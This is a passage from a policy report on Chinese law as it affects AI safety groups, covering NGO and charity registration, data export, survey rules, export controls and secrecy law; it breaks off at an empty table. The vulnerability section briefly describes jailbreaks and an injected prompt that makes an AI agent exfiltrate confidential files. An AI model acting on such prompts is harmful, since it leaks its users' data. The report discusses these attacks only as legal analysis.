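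In November 2019 the Foreign Ministry announced that Beijing police had punished Asia Catalyst, a US non-profit, and "relevant personnel" over an alleged violation in March 2018. The ministry did not specify the penalty. The China Project's *First U.S. NGO accused of breaking the Overseas NGO Law* (2019) found in police data that Asia Catalyst later obtained permission for temporary activities from July 2018 to March 2019. A later filing evidently does not protect an organisation from punishment for earlier work.

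The third case involved Nying-Jey Projects, an Australian charity that supported students, nuns and monks in Garze, a Tibetan area of Sichuan province. In April 2021 local police gave the person in charge an administrative warning for operating without registration, according to Global Times' *Australia-based NGO shut down in SW China for conducting activities without registration*. ChinaFile's *Police Issue Administrative Warning to Australian NGO, Global Times Reports* (2021) notes that the wording does not make clear whether the police objected to the lack of an office or the lack of a filing.

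None of the three worked on AI, and at least two worked on subjects or in places that the authorities already considered sensitive. The authorities treated other organisations more leniently. King & Wood Mallesons' *China Crackdown on Non Registered NGOs* (2021), a law firm's briefing, describes police visits to organisations operating in China without proper registration. Many were foundations, trade associations and membership bodies, and the police urged them to open representative offices if they wanted to stay.

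In 2021, the authorities punished an environmental group with overseas backing that had set up a network to monitor coastal waters, with 22 sites near naval facilities. Zhou's *China says foreign-funded NGO's coastal ocean data could be used for spying* describes an accusation about sensitive data, so the case is weak evidence of how the police enforce the Overseas NGO Law.

The German Marshall Fund says that the Ministry of Public Security has unlawfully confiscated grants made to Chinese recipients by foreign organisations with no activities of their own in China. It does not name the recipients or give any amounts, so the claim is hard to assess. If the claim is accurate, a mainland group could lose a grant even with a reasonable legal argument for accepting it.

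The public record is probably far from complete. The Hong Kong press brought Cheung's detention to light, and the Foreign Ministry announced the Asia Catalyst penalty some 20 months after the alleged violation. ChinaFile ended its independent tracking in August 2022. A lawyer's 2024 review on Conventus Law mentions penalties against overseas NGOs but doesn't give their number or identify those affected. A warning to a Chinese partner or a student would be even easier to miss. The small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence of low risk, particularly as many organisations may have avoided penalties by staying out of mainland China.

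### The Shanghai measures

Shanghai has gone furthest in trying to attract overseas NGOs. The Pudong provisions of January 2025 allow technology organisations to charge fees, so an AI safety organisation that had completed its filing might be able to charge companies for places at a training workshop. The provisions also mention start-up grants and rent subsidies, but only in general terms, according to Morgan Lewis.

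The district helps overseas NGOs find a supervisory unit, but an introduction does not oblige a ministry or association to accept any NGO. Morgan Lewis's claim that this help effectively removes the main bottleneck therefore seems premature.

The Lin-gang policy of January 2026 deals with the problem more directly by letting the area's own authorities supervise technology organisations, and economic organisations outside finance and taxation. This changes the incentives, because the body that decides whether to supervise an organisation now also wants international organisations to move in. Organisations in other fields get only help approaching the relevant provincial departments.

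Lin-gang also reimburses half of certain costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events. The subsidies extend to temporary activities by organisations still setting up an office. Lin-gang offers easier access to the international internet for research, which would help people who use foreign models and software every day. Other benefits include simpler currency settlement and priority access for an organisation's leaders to housing, residence permits and medical insurance.

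The national law still applies in full, and the police still decide on registration. It is too early to see much effect in the office numbers. Shanghai attracted 15 of the 62 new offices in 2025, more than anywhere else, but it and Beijing were already the two main locations, with just over half of all offices between them in 2022.

### Could an overseas AI safety organisation qualify?

On paper, many overseas AI safety groups could register under the law. For example, an American non-profit founded in 2022 to test AI models for dangerous capabilities has existed for more than two years, aims to benefit the public, and works in technology, a field the law permits. Being American does not formally disqualify it. A ministry report summarised by China Development Brief lists the United States first among the five main places of origin of overseas NGOs.

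The organisation also has to find a suitable entry in the ministry's catalogue of permitted projects. At least the entries on economic research and trade are broad and do not single out AI or any other technology. According to China Development Brief, one of them covers research and cooperation on industrial norms and standards, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Finance as possible supervisory units. An organisation that studies safety standards for AI developers could reasonably argue that this describes its work. It would also need to check local lists, such as the directory that the Beijing Public Security Bureau published in October 2024, following editions in 2017 and 2021.

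The model-testing organisation would probably have its best chance in Lin-gang, if the authorities there accept it as part of the technology sector. But an office is allowed to work only in the area stated on its certificate, and a local authority may be unwilling to supervise projects elsewhere. A Lin-gang office would therefore suit an organisation with partners in Shanghai much better than one that wanted to support a group in Beijing.

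A think tank on AI regulation would have a weaker claim to be a technology organisation, and its work is closer to the political activity that the law bans. It is unclear whether a foundation that funds AI safety but does no technical work itself would count as one.

For most of these organisations, a temporary activity would be a more realistic start than an office. Morgan Lewis recommends such activities as a relatively low-risk way to build a record with a potential supervisory unit before applying for an office. For example, a one-off workshop on model testing with a public university would give officials something concrete to judge and commit neither side beyond a year.

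It is unconfirmed whether any overseas AI safety organisation already has an office or a filed activity. Morgan Lewis, the German Marshall Fund and Conventus Law mention none in their accounts of who has registered, but they name only a few organisations. ChinaFile's copy of the register stops in July 2022, so it omits the recent growth. The ministry's current lists are the place to check, but searching them for *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) could miss an organisation whose Chinese name does not mention AI, a general foundation that funds AI safety among other causes, or a workshop filed simply as a technology exchange.

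## Can an AI safety group register as a Chinese non-profit or charity?

A group of six researchers who test AI models could probably register as a social service institution, the Chinese legal form for non-profits such as private schools, clinics and research institutes. Its chances depend on where it is. Shanghai's rules let science and technology groups apply directly to the civil affairs department, while other places may still require a professional supervisory unit to agree first. Recognition as a charity is a further step that widens the range of possible donors.

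### The three forms

| | Membership association | Foundation | Social service institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding capital | 30,000 yuan for a local body, 100,000 yuan for a national one | At least 2 million yuan; more if it raises money from the public | No single national figure; generally 100,000 yuan at city level in Shanghai |
| People | 50 individual members or 30 member organisations, plus full-time staff | A council of at least five, plus full-time staff | Full-time staff suited to the work |
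| Approval | Supervisory unit, then civil affairs department, unless direct registration applies | The same | The same |
| Typical work | Conferences, standards, services to members | Grants and charitable projects | Research, testing, advice, training |

The association figures come from the State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations (Revised in 2016)*, which cover only membership associations, despite the English title. The State Council revised the regulations again in March 2026. Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) reports that the changes mainly concern how trade associations merge, close and settle their debts. The official announcement, Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026), mentions no new founding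 conditions either, so the 2016 figures probably still apply, although some article numbers have changed.

Six people cannot form an association under these rules. The People's Government of Guangzhou Municipality's *Measures of Guangzhou Municipality for the Management of Social Organizations* (2014) requires only 15 members, but a group of six is still too small. A larger community could meet the national threshold and still be refused, because Article 13 of the 2016 regulation requires officials to reject an association if a similar one exists in the same area and they see no need for another. An official could easily decide that an existing AI society already covers safety. The regulation also defines associations as bodies formed by Chinese citizens, which makes this legal form awkward for a group with foreign founders.

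A foundation needs far more money. Under the State Council's 2004 regulation on foundations, even one that does not raise money from the public must have 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in cash. That could be a year's budget or more for a group of six researchers. A foundation makes more sense for a wealthy donor who wants to support several safety groups.

That leaves the social service institution, which older rules call a "private non-enterprise unit". Shanghai's current rules, in the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Notice on Matters Related to the Registration of Social Service Organizations* (2025), are in force until April 2030. Besides the 100,000 yuan, they require that at least two-thirds of the capital come from non-state sources and that the group have the right to use its office for at least a year. Districts set their own capital requirements for the institutions they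 register. The founders cannot take the money back, because any surplus and any assets left when the institution closes must go to public-benefit work.

Research institutes already use this form. Xu Jialiang, commenting in the newspaper Wenhui Bao in September 2024, gave two Shanghai examples, an institute for mathematics and interdisciplinary studies and one for blockchain research. Shanghai's science commission and finance bureau confirmed in December 2025 that the city's "new-type" research bodies, which do research for public purposes, can be social service institutions, companies or a flexible kind of public institution.

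The 100,000 yuan may be the easiest condition to meet. Rules that Fengxian, a district of Shanghai, issued in July 2025 for science and technology institutions call for founders with authority and influence in their field. People with a scientific or technical background must hold the key posts. A group of recent graduates could have trouble persuading the district that they are experts. Applicants also submit the expert team's CVs, qualifications and achievements, and a list of research equipment, which could be short for a group that tests models on rented computers. However, the district's list of permitted work includes research, testing, technical advice, training and public education, which covers most of what a technical AI safety group does.

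### Who has to approve

Under the ordinary "dual management" system, a non-profit answers to two authorities. The civil affairs department registers it and inspects it each year. The professional supervisory unit examines the application before registration and then oversees the group's work. Song's *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a presentation on Sichuan provincial policy, lists the unit's tasks, which include conducting special reviews of foreign-related activities, taking part in the annual inspection and giving guidance on winding up. Sichuan's list of 38 supervisory duties assigns nine to the unit and 11 to the civil affairs department.

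A supervisory unit may not charge an association for supervising it, so it has little incentive to take one on, and it is free to refuse. The same is true of units that consider taking on overseas NGOs. A unit can also end a group's existence by withdrawing. In Fengxian, an institution whose unit steps down must find another within 90 days or apply to deregister.

From 2013, officials experimented with letting four types of non-profit skip the supervisory unit: trade associations, science and technology groups, charities and community service groups. A 2016 policy document from the central Party and government offices confirmed the four types but defined them narrowly. Science and technology groups qualify if they carry out academic research and exchange in "natural science and engineering". Charities qualify if they help with needs such as poverty, illness, disability, disaster relief and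 schooling. All other groups still need a supervisory unit.

A group that researches how to stop a model from deceiving its users fits the science and technology type well. A think tank that studies AI regulation would need a supervisory unit, because it doesn't fit that type or resemble a poverty charity. A group that does both kinds of work is harder to classify. Under the 2016 document, officials are to look closely at the names and scope of groups that cross several fields, and to prefer a clear main business. The group could register for its technical work alone, but it would have to keep to that scope. Officials can suspend an association that goes beyond its charter, and in serious cases cancel its registration.

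Direct registration is still available in some places but not others. Shanghai's direct registration rules took effect in their current form in April 2024 and run until March 2029. They use the national definition of science and technology groups and give officials 30 working days to decide. Officials may consult other departments first, so a science or security department could still object. In July 2024, the civil affairs bureau of Changshou, a district of Chongqing, scrapped its ten-year-old notice on direct registration and announced that it would strictly apply dual management.

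The position in Beijing, where Concordia AI is based, is less clear. The city's model charter for associations lets groups without a supervisory unit delete the clauses about one. Such groups therefore exist, but the charter does not show whether a new science group can still register without a supervisory unit.

Officials may not offer direct registration even where the rules allow it. China Development Brief's *A report on the Policy Environment for Chinese NGOs* found that some qualifying organisations were still told to find a supervisory unit. Fengxian's rules could easily produce the same result, because they require the district science commission to approve every science and technology institution, and only a later article exempts those that city rules allow to apply directly. An applicant might reasonably visit the commission anyway, since the civil affairs department is likely to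 ask for the commission's opinion.

Direct registration is vulnerable because it rests on policy documents rather than regulations. The 2016 regulation on associations still requires a supervisory unit's consent, and the central authorities asked the same year for amendments to match the new policy. In 2018 the government published a draft general regulation to cover all three forms, but it does not appear to have become law. The Ministry of Civil Affairs still cited three separate regulations in February 2025, and the State Council's revision of March 2026 kept the one on associations. A district can therefore withdraw direct registration by issuing a short notice, as Changshou did. A small group can check whether direct registration is available in practice by asking the local civil affairs department if it has directly registered any comparable research institute in the past year.

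### Communist Party organisations

Any non-profit with at least three full Party members is expected to form a Party organisation. Under the 2016 policy document, a new non-profit that meets the conditions should form one when it is founded. The Party can send an instructor or liaison officer to a non-profit that does not meet them. A six-person group with one Party member would therefore have no Party branch of its own, but the Party could still assign an outside official to it.

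Under the document, Party organisations give opinions on important decisions, major spending, large donations and foreign-related activities. An AI safety group that wanted to accept a large foreign grant would expect to discuss it with its Party branch as well as its board. The branch secretary normally comes from inside the organisation, but higher Party bodies can appoint a secretary for a large non-profit or one with no suitable candidate.

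These requirements now appear in registration and inspection documents. Fengxian asks applicants for a written pledge on Party work, and Beijing's model charter commits an association to setting up a Party organisation. Since January 2026, national rules have required associations to submit a report on Party work with the usual documents for their annual inspection. Inspectors also check where an association's money came from. Shanghai's civil affairs bureau (2026) plans to help improve how Party organisations take part in major decisions.

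None of this automatically ends a group's independence as defined earlier, because its own people may still decide what it does. In a group of six, the Party secretary might be one of the founders, and the branch might rarely disagree with the rest of the staff. The branch would matter more if the group wanted to publish something that officials disliked, because it would give the authorities an early and legitimate way to object.

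### Becoming a charity

A non-profit does not have to be a charity. Under the National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a charity is a social organisation that meets extra conditions. The revised law took effect on 5 September 2024 (Xinhua, *China amends charity law*, 2023). A new group can apply to register as a charity, and an existing association, foundation or social service institution can apply to be recognised as one. The civil affairs department must decide within 30 days for a new group and 20 days for an existing one. It may extend either deadline by up to 60 days in special circumstances, and must give written reasons for a refusal.

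The Charity Law does not exempt charities from finding a supervisory unit. Article 20 leaves the details of registration to the State Council, whose regulations still require one. *Cultivate Aridity and Deprive them of Air*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, notes that the law does not include direct registration.

AI safety should fit the law's list of charitable purposes, although the list does not mention it. Article 3 includes the development of "education, science, culture, health, sports", so technical research could count as science and a free course as education. It also includes preventing "pollution and other public hazards", but that item is mainly about the environment, and an official may not accept that it covers an AI-assisted pandemic. Policy research could rely on the final item, which covers other public-interest activities, but this leaves more to the official's judgement.

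The Charity Law thus covers more purposes than the charity category for direct registration. An AI safety group does not help the poor or the sick, so it could not use that category to register without a supervisory unit. It would have to register as a science and technology group and then apply for recognition as a charity.

From its first day, a charity may raise money from specific potential donors, such as its sponsors, council members and ordinary members. It may appeal to the general public only once it holds the public fundraising qualification, for which it can apply after one year (two under the 2016 version of the law). Even then, it must file a plan for each campaign and run any online appeal on a platform that the ministry has designated, so a link to a payment code on the group's own website would not be enough.

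A group that wants to make only an occasional public appeal has a simpler route under Article 26, which lets an organisation or individual without a public fundraising qualification work with a charity that has one. The charity must first assess its partner and sign a written agreement. It then runs the appeal, receives the money and keeps the accounts. The group would have to convince the charity's staff that AI safety is a suitable cause, and the staff might find it harder to explain to the public than medical care or school meals. CBCGDF's *Six Highlights of the New Charity Law* (2024), a Chinese charity's summary, presents better rules on public fundraising as one of the revision's main changes.

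Chinese companies can deduct charitable donations of up to 12% of their annual profit from taxable income, and can carry any excess forward for three years. Individuals can generally deduct donations of up to 30% of their taxable income. The recipient must normally be on an official list of organisations that qualify for deductible donations, so being a recognised charity is not enough. The deduction could matter a good deal to a Shenzhen technology company considering a large gift, but would not benefit an American foundation that pays no Chinese tax.

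The Charity Law does not ban donations from abroad. It requires charities to include their cooperation with overseas organisations and individuals in their annual reports, and it forbids them to accept donations with unlawful conditions. But under Article 2, special provisions in other laws take precedence, so a foreign foundation still has to comply with the Overseas NGO Law. For groups under dual management, the 2016 policy document also makes the supervisory unit responsible for overseeing donations from abroad.

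Registration still has a large advantage for a group with foreign supporters, whether or not the group becomes a charity. Unlike a company, a six-person institute registered as a social organisation could itself file a foreign donor's temporary activity with the police, if its supervisory unit and the police did not object.

### Working as a branch of an existing association

A group that cannot register on its own could try to join an established association as a specialist committee. For example, a national computing society might set up a committee on AI safety and let the group run it. The committee would not be a separate legal person, but it could use the society's name and contacts without finding 50 members or a supervisory unit of its own.

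This option became less attractive on 1 August 2026, when the Ministry of Civil Affairs' Order No. 85 took effect. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *New Rules on Branch and Representative Offices of Social Organizations* (2026), calls the order the first unified set of rules for such branches. A branch may not open a bank account, set its own membership fees or sign a donation agreement without authorisation. It also may not send its income to another organisation or person. A donor wanting to support the safety committee would have to pay the society and trust it to pass on the benefit.

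Order No. 85 also bars associations from creating regional branches or sub-branches. The safety committee therefore could not open a "Shanghai chapter", and a study group under it might attract attention if it began to run its own events. Existing branches have 12 months to comply, so some associations will probably merge or close committees before August 2027. This makes it a poor time to ask for a new committee, particularly on a subject that the association's leaders do not know well.

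The association also carries more of the risk, because the authorities can hold it responsible if it fails to stop a branch from taking unauthorised donations or cooperating with an illegal social organisation. A society that hosted an AI safety committee would therefore have good reason to check every outside group the committee worked with, including informal ones.

### What happens to groups that do not register

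China does not require every gathering of people with a common interest to register. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *Measures for the Dissolution of Illegal Social Organizations* (2025), in force since May 2025, apply mainly to unregistered groups that operate "under the name of" an association, foundation or social service institution. They also cover groups that keep operating after losing their registration, and associations that start work while still preparing to register.

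An active community that decides to become an official association could break the last rule by accident. Once preparations begin, its founders may not run courses or conferences in the name of the future association. The 2016 policy document also bars them from advertising the preparations or appealing for funds to the general public, so they could not crowdfund the founding capital.

Anyone may report a suspected illegal organisation. *Measures to Ban Illegal Social Organizations Issued* (Luo, 2025) explains that investigators can question those involved, inspect premises, copy contracts and accounts, and preserve electronic data. If they confirm the violation, they can ban the group. The regulation on associations also provides for confiscating illegal property, and for police penalties where the conduct is not a crime. A group that has done little harm can avoid a ban if it disbands promptly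 after a warning.

The authorities have also put pressure on the people and businesses around such groups. In March 2021, the ministry and other departments began a campaign with six prohibitions. It barred companies, public institutions and registered non-profits from dealing with illegal social organisations, and Party members from joining them. It also barred the media from publicising them, venues from hosting them, internet companies from giving them space online and banks from serving them. According to the Made in China Journal essay, an official predicted that the organisations would "gradually die off through a lack of oxygen". The essay argues that the policy was meant to remove the grey area in which unregistered groups had worked with tacit approval.

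That grey area has shrunk but has probably not disappeared. Civil affairs departments handled 1,066 cases in 2024, according to *Registration mandatory for social organizations* (Cheng, 2025), in a country with about 881,600 registered social organisations. In 2025 they banned 203 groups, and another 660 disbanded voluntarily or after persuasion, according to *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名* (Li Yumei, 2026). The main targets were groups that falsely suggested official backing, often by putting "China" or "National" in their names. One was a "China Low-Altitude Economy Alliance", named after the fast-growing drone and air taxi business, so working on a fashionable technology does not protect a group.

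An AI safety group's legal risk therefore depends heavily on its name and how it operates. Ten friends who meet weekly to read papers are unlikely to count as an illegal social organisation. If they called themselves the "China AI Safety Association", elected a president and collected membership fees, they would fit the definition closely. An online chat group with a plain name carries little risk under these rules, even with several hundred members, but one that issues certificates and signs up "member organisations" could look like an unregistered association. If it charges for courses, it may also need a training permit from a different authority.

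Student clubs have a clearer exemption. The 2016 regulation does not require registration for a group that an institution has approved and that operates only inside it. An AI safety club at a Beijing university is therefore lawful if the university approves it, and it does not need to contact the civil affairs department. But if clubs at five universities formed a joint network with its own name, officers and budget, no single university's approval would cover it. The students could instead keep the clubs separate and hold occasional joint events, or ask one university to host the programme officially.

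## What do China's data, secrecy and counter-espionage laws restrict?

For AI safety groups, these laws mainly restrict sending personal records abroad, surveying people for a foreign client, telling foreigners about unfixed software flaws and handling unpublished government information. Most AI safety work is allowed. For example, a mainland group may test a Chinese model, publish the scores in English and explain published policy to foreign readers.

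| Activity | Main rules | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Sending personal data abroad | Personal Information Protection Law; 2024 cross-border data rules | Up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for refusing to correct a breach; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases |
| Exporting important data | Data Security Law; 2025 network data regulations | Up to 1 million yuan; up to 10 million in serious cases |
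| Surveying people for a foreign client | 2004 survey measures; 2017 statistics regulations | Up to 2 million yuan, or up to three times the illegal gains if those reach 500,000 yuan |
| Disclosing software flaws | 2021 vulnerability rules; Cybersecurity Law | Up to 100,000 yuan; up to 1 million in serious cases |
| Exporting controlled technology | Technology import and export regulations | Up to five times the illegal gains; possible prosecution |
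| Giving secrets or intelligence to foreigners | Counter-Espionage Law; State Secrets Law; Criminal Law | For an organisation, up to 500,000 yuan or five times large gains; for a person, up to 15 days' detention, or prison if the conduct is a crime |

### Sending applicant lists and interview records abroad

The Personal Information Protection Law covers any recorded information about an identifiable person. This includes an applicant's CV, and also an interview transcript with the name removed if a reader could still work out who was speaking, which is easy in so small a field. Giving someone abroad access to personal information counts as exporting it, so a group that keeps such information in a spreadsheet in Beijing exports it if a funder in London can open the file.

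Before the transfer, the group must tell people who will receive their data and why, and must usually ask for their separate consent. It also has to assess the risks in writing and keep the assessment for three years. Whether it must deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as well depends on the numbers. The CAC relaxed these in March 2024:

| People whose data leaves the mainland in a calendar year | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data |
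|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No filing | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No filing | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The CAC drafted the standard contract, which the exporter signs with the foreign recipient and files with the CAC's provincial office. In a security assessment, the CAC itself decides whether the data may leave China.

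A course with 300 applicants is far below the first threshold for ordinary data. But sensitive data includes health, religion, bank accounts and anything about children under 14, so a single question about medical needs could trigger the contract requirement. Interview notes are harder to classify. A researcher's criticism of an employer is not on the law's list, but the list is open-ended and covers information whose leak could easily harm someone's dignity or safety.

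New rules for small organisations took effect on 1 September 2026. They define a small handler as one that processes the data of fewer than 100,000 people, according to MLex's *China tailors privacy rules for small data handlers* (2026). Almost any AI safety group would qualify. China Briefing reports that small handlers are exempt from the general procedures for exporting data and face lower penalties under certain conditions. The exemption would matter most for sensitive data, since exporting ordinary data on so few people already required no filing. Small handlers must still inform people and protect their records. The law firm CMS notes that the rules simplify how handlers comply and do not aim to lower the level of protection. A registered overseas NGO has the same basic duties when its mainland office sends participants' records to headquarters.

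### Exporting important data

The network data regulations, in force since January 2025, define important data by the harm that its leak, alteration or misuse could do directly to national security, the economy, social stability or public health, so it need not be about people. Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of important data in their own fields. Anyone who wants to send important data abroad must first pass a CAC security assessment, whatever the quantity. The CAC has 45 working days to decide after it accepts an application, or longer if the case is complicated.

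That definition would worry any group that tests dangerous capabilities. A recommended national standard from 2024, GB/T 43697, makes it more specific by listing factors for identifying important data, including unpublished methods of cyberattack and information that someone could use to make biological weapons. The full transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen more transmissible might contain such information, though a table of model scores does not.

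The regulations also contain a safeguard that helps small groups a good deal. A group does not have to submit its data for assessment as important data unless an authority has told it that the data is important or has publicly announced that data of that kind is. A group with ordinary test results and no such notice can therefore send them abroad without asking the CAC. The safeguard applies only to the export assessment. It does not protect anyone who sends a state secret or a controlled technology, and organisations are still expected to identify and declare important data where official rules set out how to do so.

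### Surveying people for a foreign client

The survey rules are less well known than the data laws and easier to break by accident. The National Bureau of Statistics issued measures in 2004 that cover market research and "social surveys", which collect information through questionnaires, interviews, observation or other methods. A survey is foreign-related if someone overseas commissions it, pays for it, helps to run it or receives the data. Only licensed survey organisations may carry out foreign-related surveys, and those that are social surveys also need advance approval from the statistics authorities, who see the questionnaire.

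If an institute in Oxford paid a Beijing group to ask 1,000 residents whether they would trust an AI doctor, the group would break the rules unless it had a licence, however harmless the questions were. It could hire a licensed firm to apply for approval and do the fieldwork, but this would cost more, and officials would read the questions first.

The measures set no minimum number of respondents, so their wording could also cover interviews with 15 AI researchers for a foreign think tank. They don't define the line between a conversation and a survey, though a chat with colleagues at a conference is not a survey in the ordinary sense. A group that funds its own survey and publishes the results for everyone faces much less legal risk, because it has no foreign client.

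### Reporting flaws found in AI models

Since September 2021, China has restricted what people who find or publish security vulnerabilities in network hardware or software may disclose. They may not publish a vulnerability before the product's maker has a fix, unless they and the maker have assessed the need together and reported it to the authorities. They also may not release tools made specifically to exploit a flaw, or give unpublished details to any overseas organisation or person except the maker.

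The rules do not mention AI models or define "vulnerability". They clearly cover a bug that lets one chatbot user read another's conversations, since that is an ordinary software flaw. Calling a model's bad medical advice, or its deception of a user in a test, a security vulnerability would stretch the term.

It is hard to say whether the vulnerability rules cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The weakness lies in what the model has learned, so the developer may be unable to fix it with a single patch. The rules seem unlikely to apply to a prompt that only produces rude jokes. But a prompt that makes an AI agent with access to an office network send out confidential files does the same damage as a conventional exploit, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as one. A group can avoid most of this risk by telling the developer first and publishing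 success rates without the working prompts, as many testers elsewhere already do.

The Cybersecurity Law, as revised for 2026, has a new clause committing the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported the clause as a sign of continued policy attention, but it gives independent testers no right of access and no legal protection. The larger change for testers is the increase in penalties. An organisation that unlawfully publishes vulnerability information now faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the previous maximum.

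### Sharing models, tools and results abroad

China prohibits the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. Exporters can send the rest abroad without a licence but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the controlled lists, and took comments until 15 November.

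The plan's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final lists come into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. The announcement includes no separate penalty for failing to register.

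According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), the proposed rules would require a licence for a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 calculations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) or if it ranks in the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not, but it ranks in the top ten. A small safety group is very unlikely to have trained a comparable model.

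An AI safety group could easily hold a copy of a developer's model. Export controls don't cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers, so the group may share published weights. But if a developer gave it unreleased weights to test before launch, sending them to a colleague abroad could be an illegal export as well as a breach of contract.

Testing tools deserve more attention than model weights. The draft would restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities and ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. A safety group might build either to test what a model can do. Rong also lists thresholds for AI agents, such as planning a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 90% of them succeeding. An advanced automated testing tool might meet that threshold, but a fixed set of test questions would not.

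The ministries have tried to protect research cooperation. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that automatic licences would be available for open-sourcing AI technology, for joint research using overseas resources and for work on international standards, so exporters could in most cases file and export at once. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through a website or an API, which lets programs query it remotely, would not count as an export. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account that ChinaTechNews cites in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

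In July 2026, the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) summarised a Reuters report that Chinese officials might make leaking proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The October announcement did not do so.

Some restrictions depend on who receives the material. In August 2026 the Ministry of Commerce barred people and organisations in China from dealing with seven US entities, one of them an NGO, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. Cooperating with a listed entity is illegal even if the material is a public dataset.

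Founders who move part of their work overseas also face a regulation that took effect in July 2026. It bars Chinese investors abroad from unauthorised use of prohibited technology or data, including through staff transfers and training events, as Jennings (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. Its penalties are additional to those in the data and export laws, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. A training course based on published papers shouldn't cause difficulty, but one that taught a restricted method to a team in Singapore could.

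### Interviewing officials and writing about policy

Secrecy law poses a greater risk to a policy analyst than the data rules do, because its penalties are heavier and its tests vaguer. The Counter-Espionage Law used to protect state secrets and intelligence. The July 2023 revision added other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", without defining them. The offence still requires an act such as stealing, buying or illegally providing the material for a foreign organisation or person, so it does not cover summarising a published regulation for readers in London.

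Unpublished material is riskier to share abroad. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to someone overseas normally carries five to ten years in prison, with less for minor cases and more for the gravest. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters that concern national security and interests and either are not public or, under official rules, should not be. It also said the offence can cover a document without a secrecy mark if the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security.

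The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law introduced a milder category called "work secrets", which are matters that arise in official work and are not state secrets, but whose leak would cause "certain adverse effects". State bodies and their staff have to protect them. The law provides no penalty for an outsider who merely hears a work secret, but if the outsider passes it to a foreign client, investigators could still ask whether it was intelligence.

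The rule on work secrets makes interviews less informative even when the interviewer has done nothing wrong. For example, an analyst might ask a member of a standards committee why a clause on model testing was removed from a draft. The member can safely answer from the published comments, but an account of an argument between two ministries in a closed meeting could easily be a work secret. The member may refuse to discuss either, since saying nothing carries no risk.

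Groups that advise the government face the most risk under these laws because they see drafts that outsiders don't. They need to separate what they learn on committees from what they write for foreign subscribers. A state laboratory that co-writes a report will normally do its own secrecy review before the report is released.

### The 2023 cases and what safety groups publish

In 2023 the authorities acted against several firms that gathered information for foreign clients. In March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April, police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company. In May, state television showed raids on Capvision, a network that connected paying clients with industry experts. State television accused the firm of failing to guard against espionage, and reported that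 one of the experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, had received six years in prison for supplying secrets and intelligence.

The cases had different legal grounds. Beijing's statistics bureau took about 10.7 million yuan from Mintz in confiscated income and fines for conducting foreign-related surveys without approval. The firm's detained employees were free by March 2025. Neither Bain nor the police explained the questioning in any detail. All three actions began before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, so they aren't evidence of how the police use its broader definition of espionage. But the Mintz case shows that the authorities will enforce the older survey rules against a firm with offices and lawyers, and that staff can be detained long before any penalty is announced.

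Like these firms, AI safety groups interview specialists, write for foreigners and may take foreign money. But a safety group that publishes its findings for everyone does not investigate companies and individuals for private clients, as Mintz did, or sell access to people with inside knowledge, as Capvision did. It would look much more like Capvision if it paid engineers at Chinese developers to describe unreleased models to a foreign foundation.

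What mainland groups publish in English is the best evidence of what the authorities tolerate. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that Chinese and foreign developers' safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it said that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. Its newsletter has also analysed expert drafts of an AI law and the dangers of openly releasing powerful models. None of this is flattering to the industry, and foreign readers can find it with an ordinary search.

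State-linked researchers publish critical results too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against being used in cyberattacks. The think tank has official protection that a small group lacks, so its freedom to publish is weaker evidence than Concordia's of what small groups can publish. Published work also doesn't show what either organization chose to leave out.

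Much of the remaining caution comes from vague wording. The laws clearly forbid conducting an unapproved survey for a foreign client or exporting data that officials have declared important. They do not forbid a report that criticises a Chinese model's safety, but a cautious director might drop one because nobody can say exactly what relates to "national security and interests". A lawyer can help apply the clear rules by counting records or checking a list, but even a good lawyer can offer little more than an estimate of whether the vague wording covers a particular report.

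### Sending biological test results to London

Suppose a group in Beijing puts 400 questions about dangerous pathogens to a Chinese model and has 12 biologists grade the answers. The group finds that a jailbreak makes the model much more helpful to a would-be attacker. A research partner in London asks for the results. The group could send several kinds of material, and the law treats them differently.

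| Material | Main legal issue | Sensible course |
|---|---|---|
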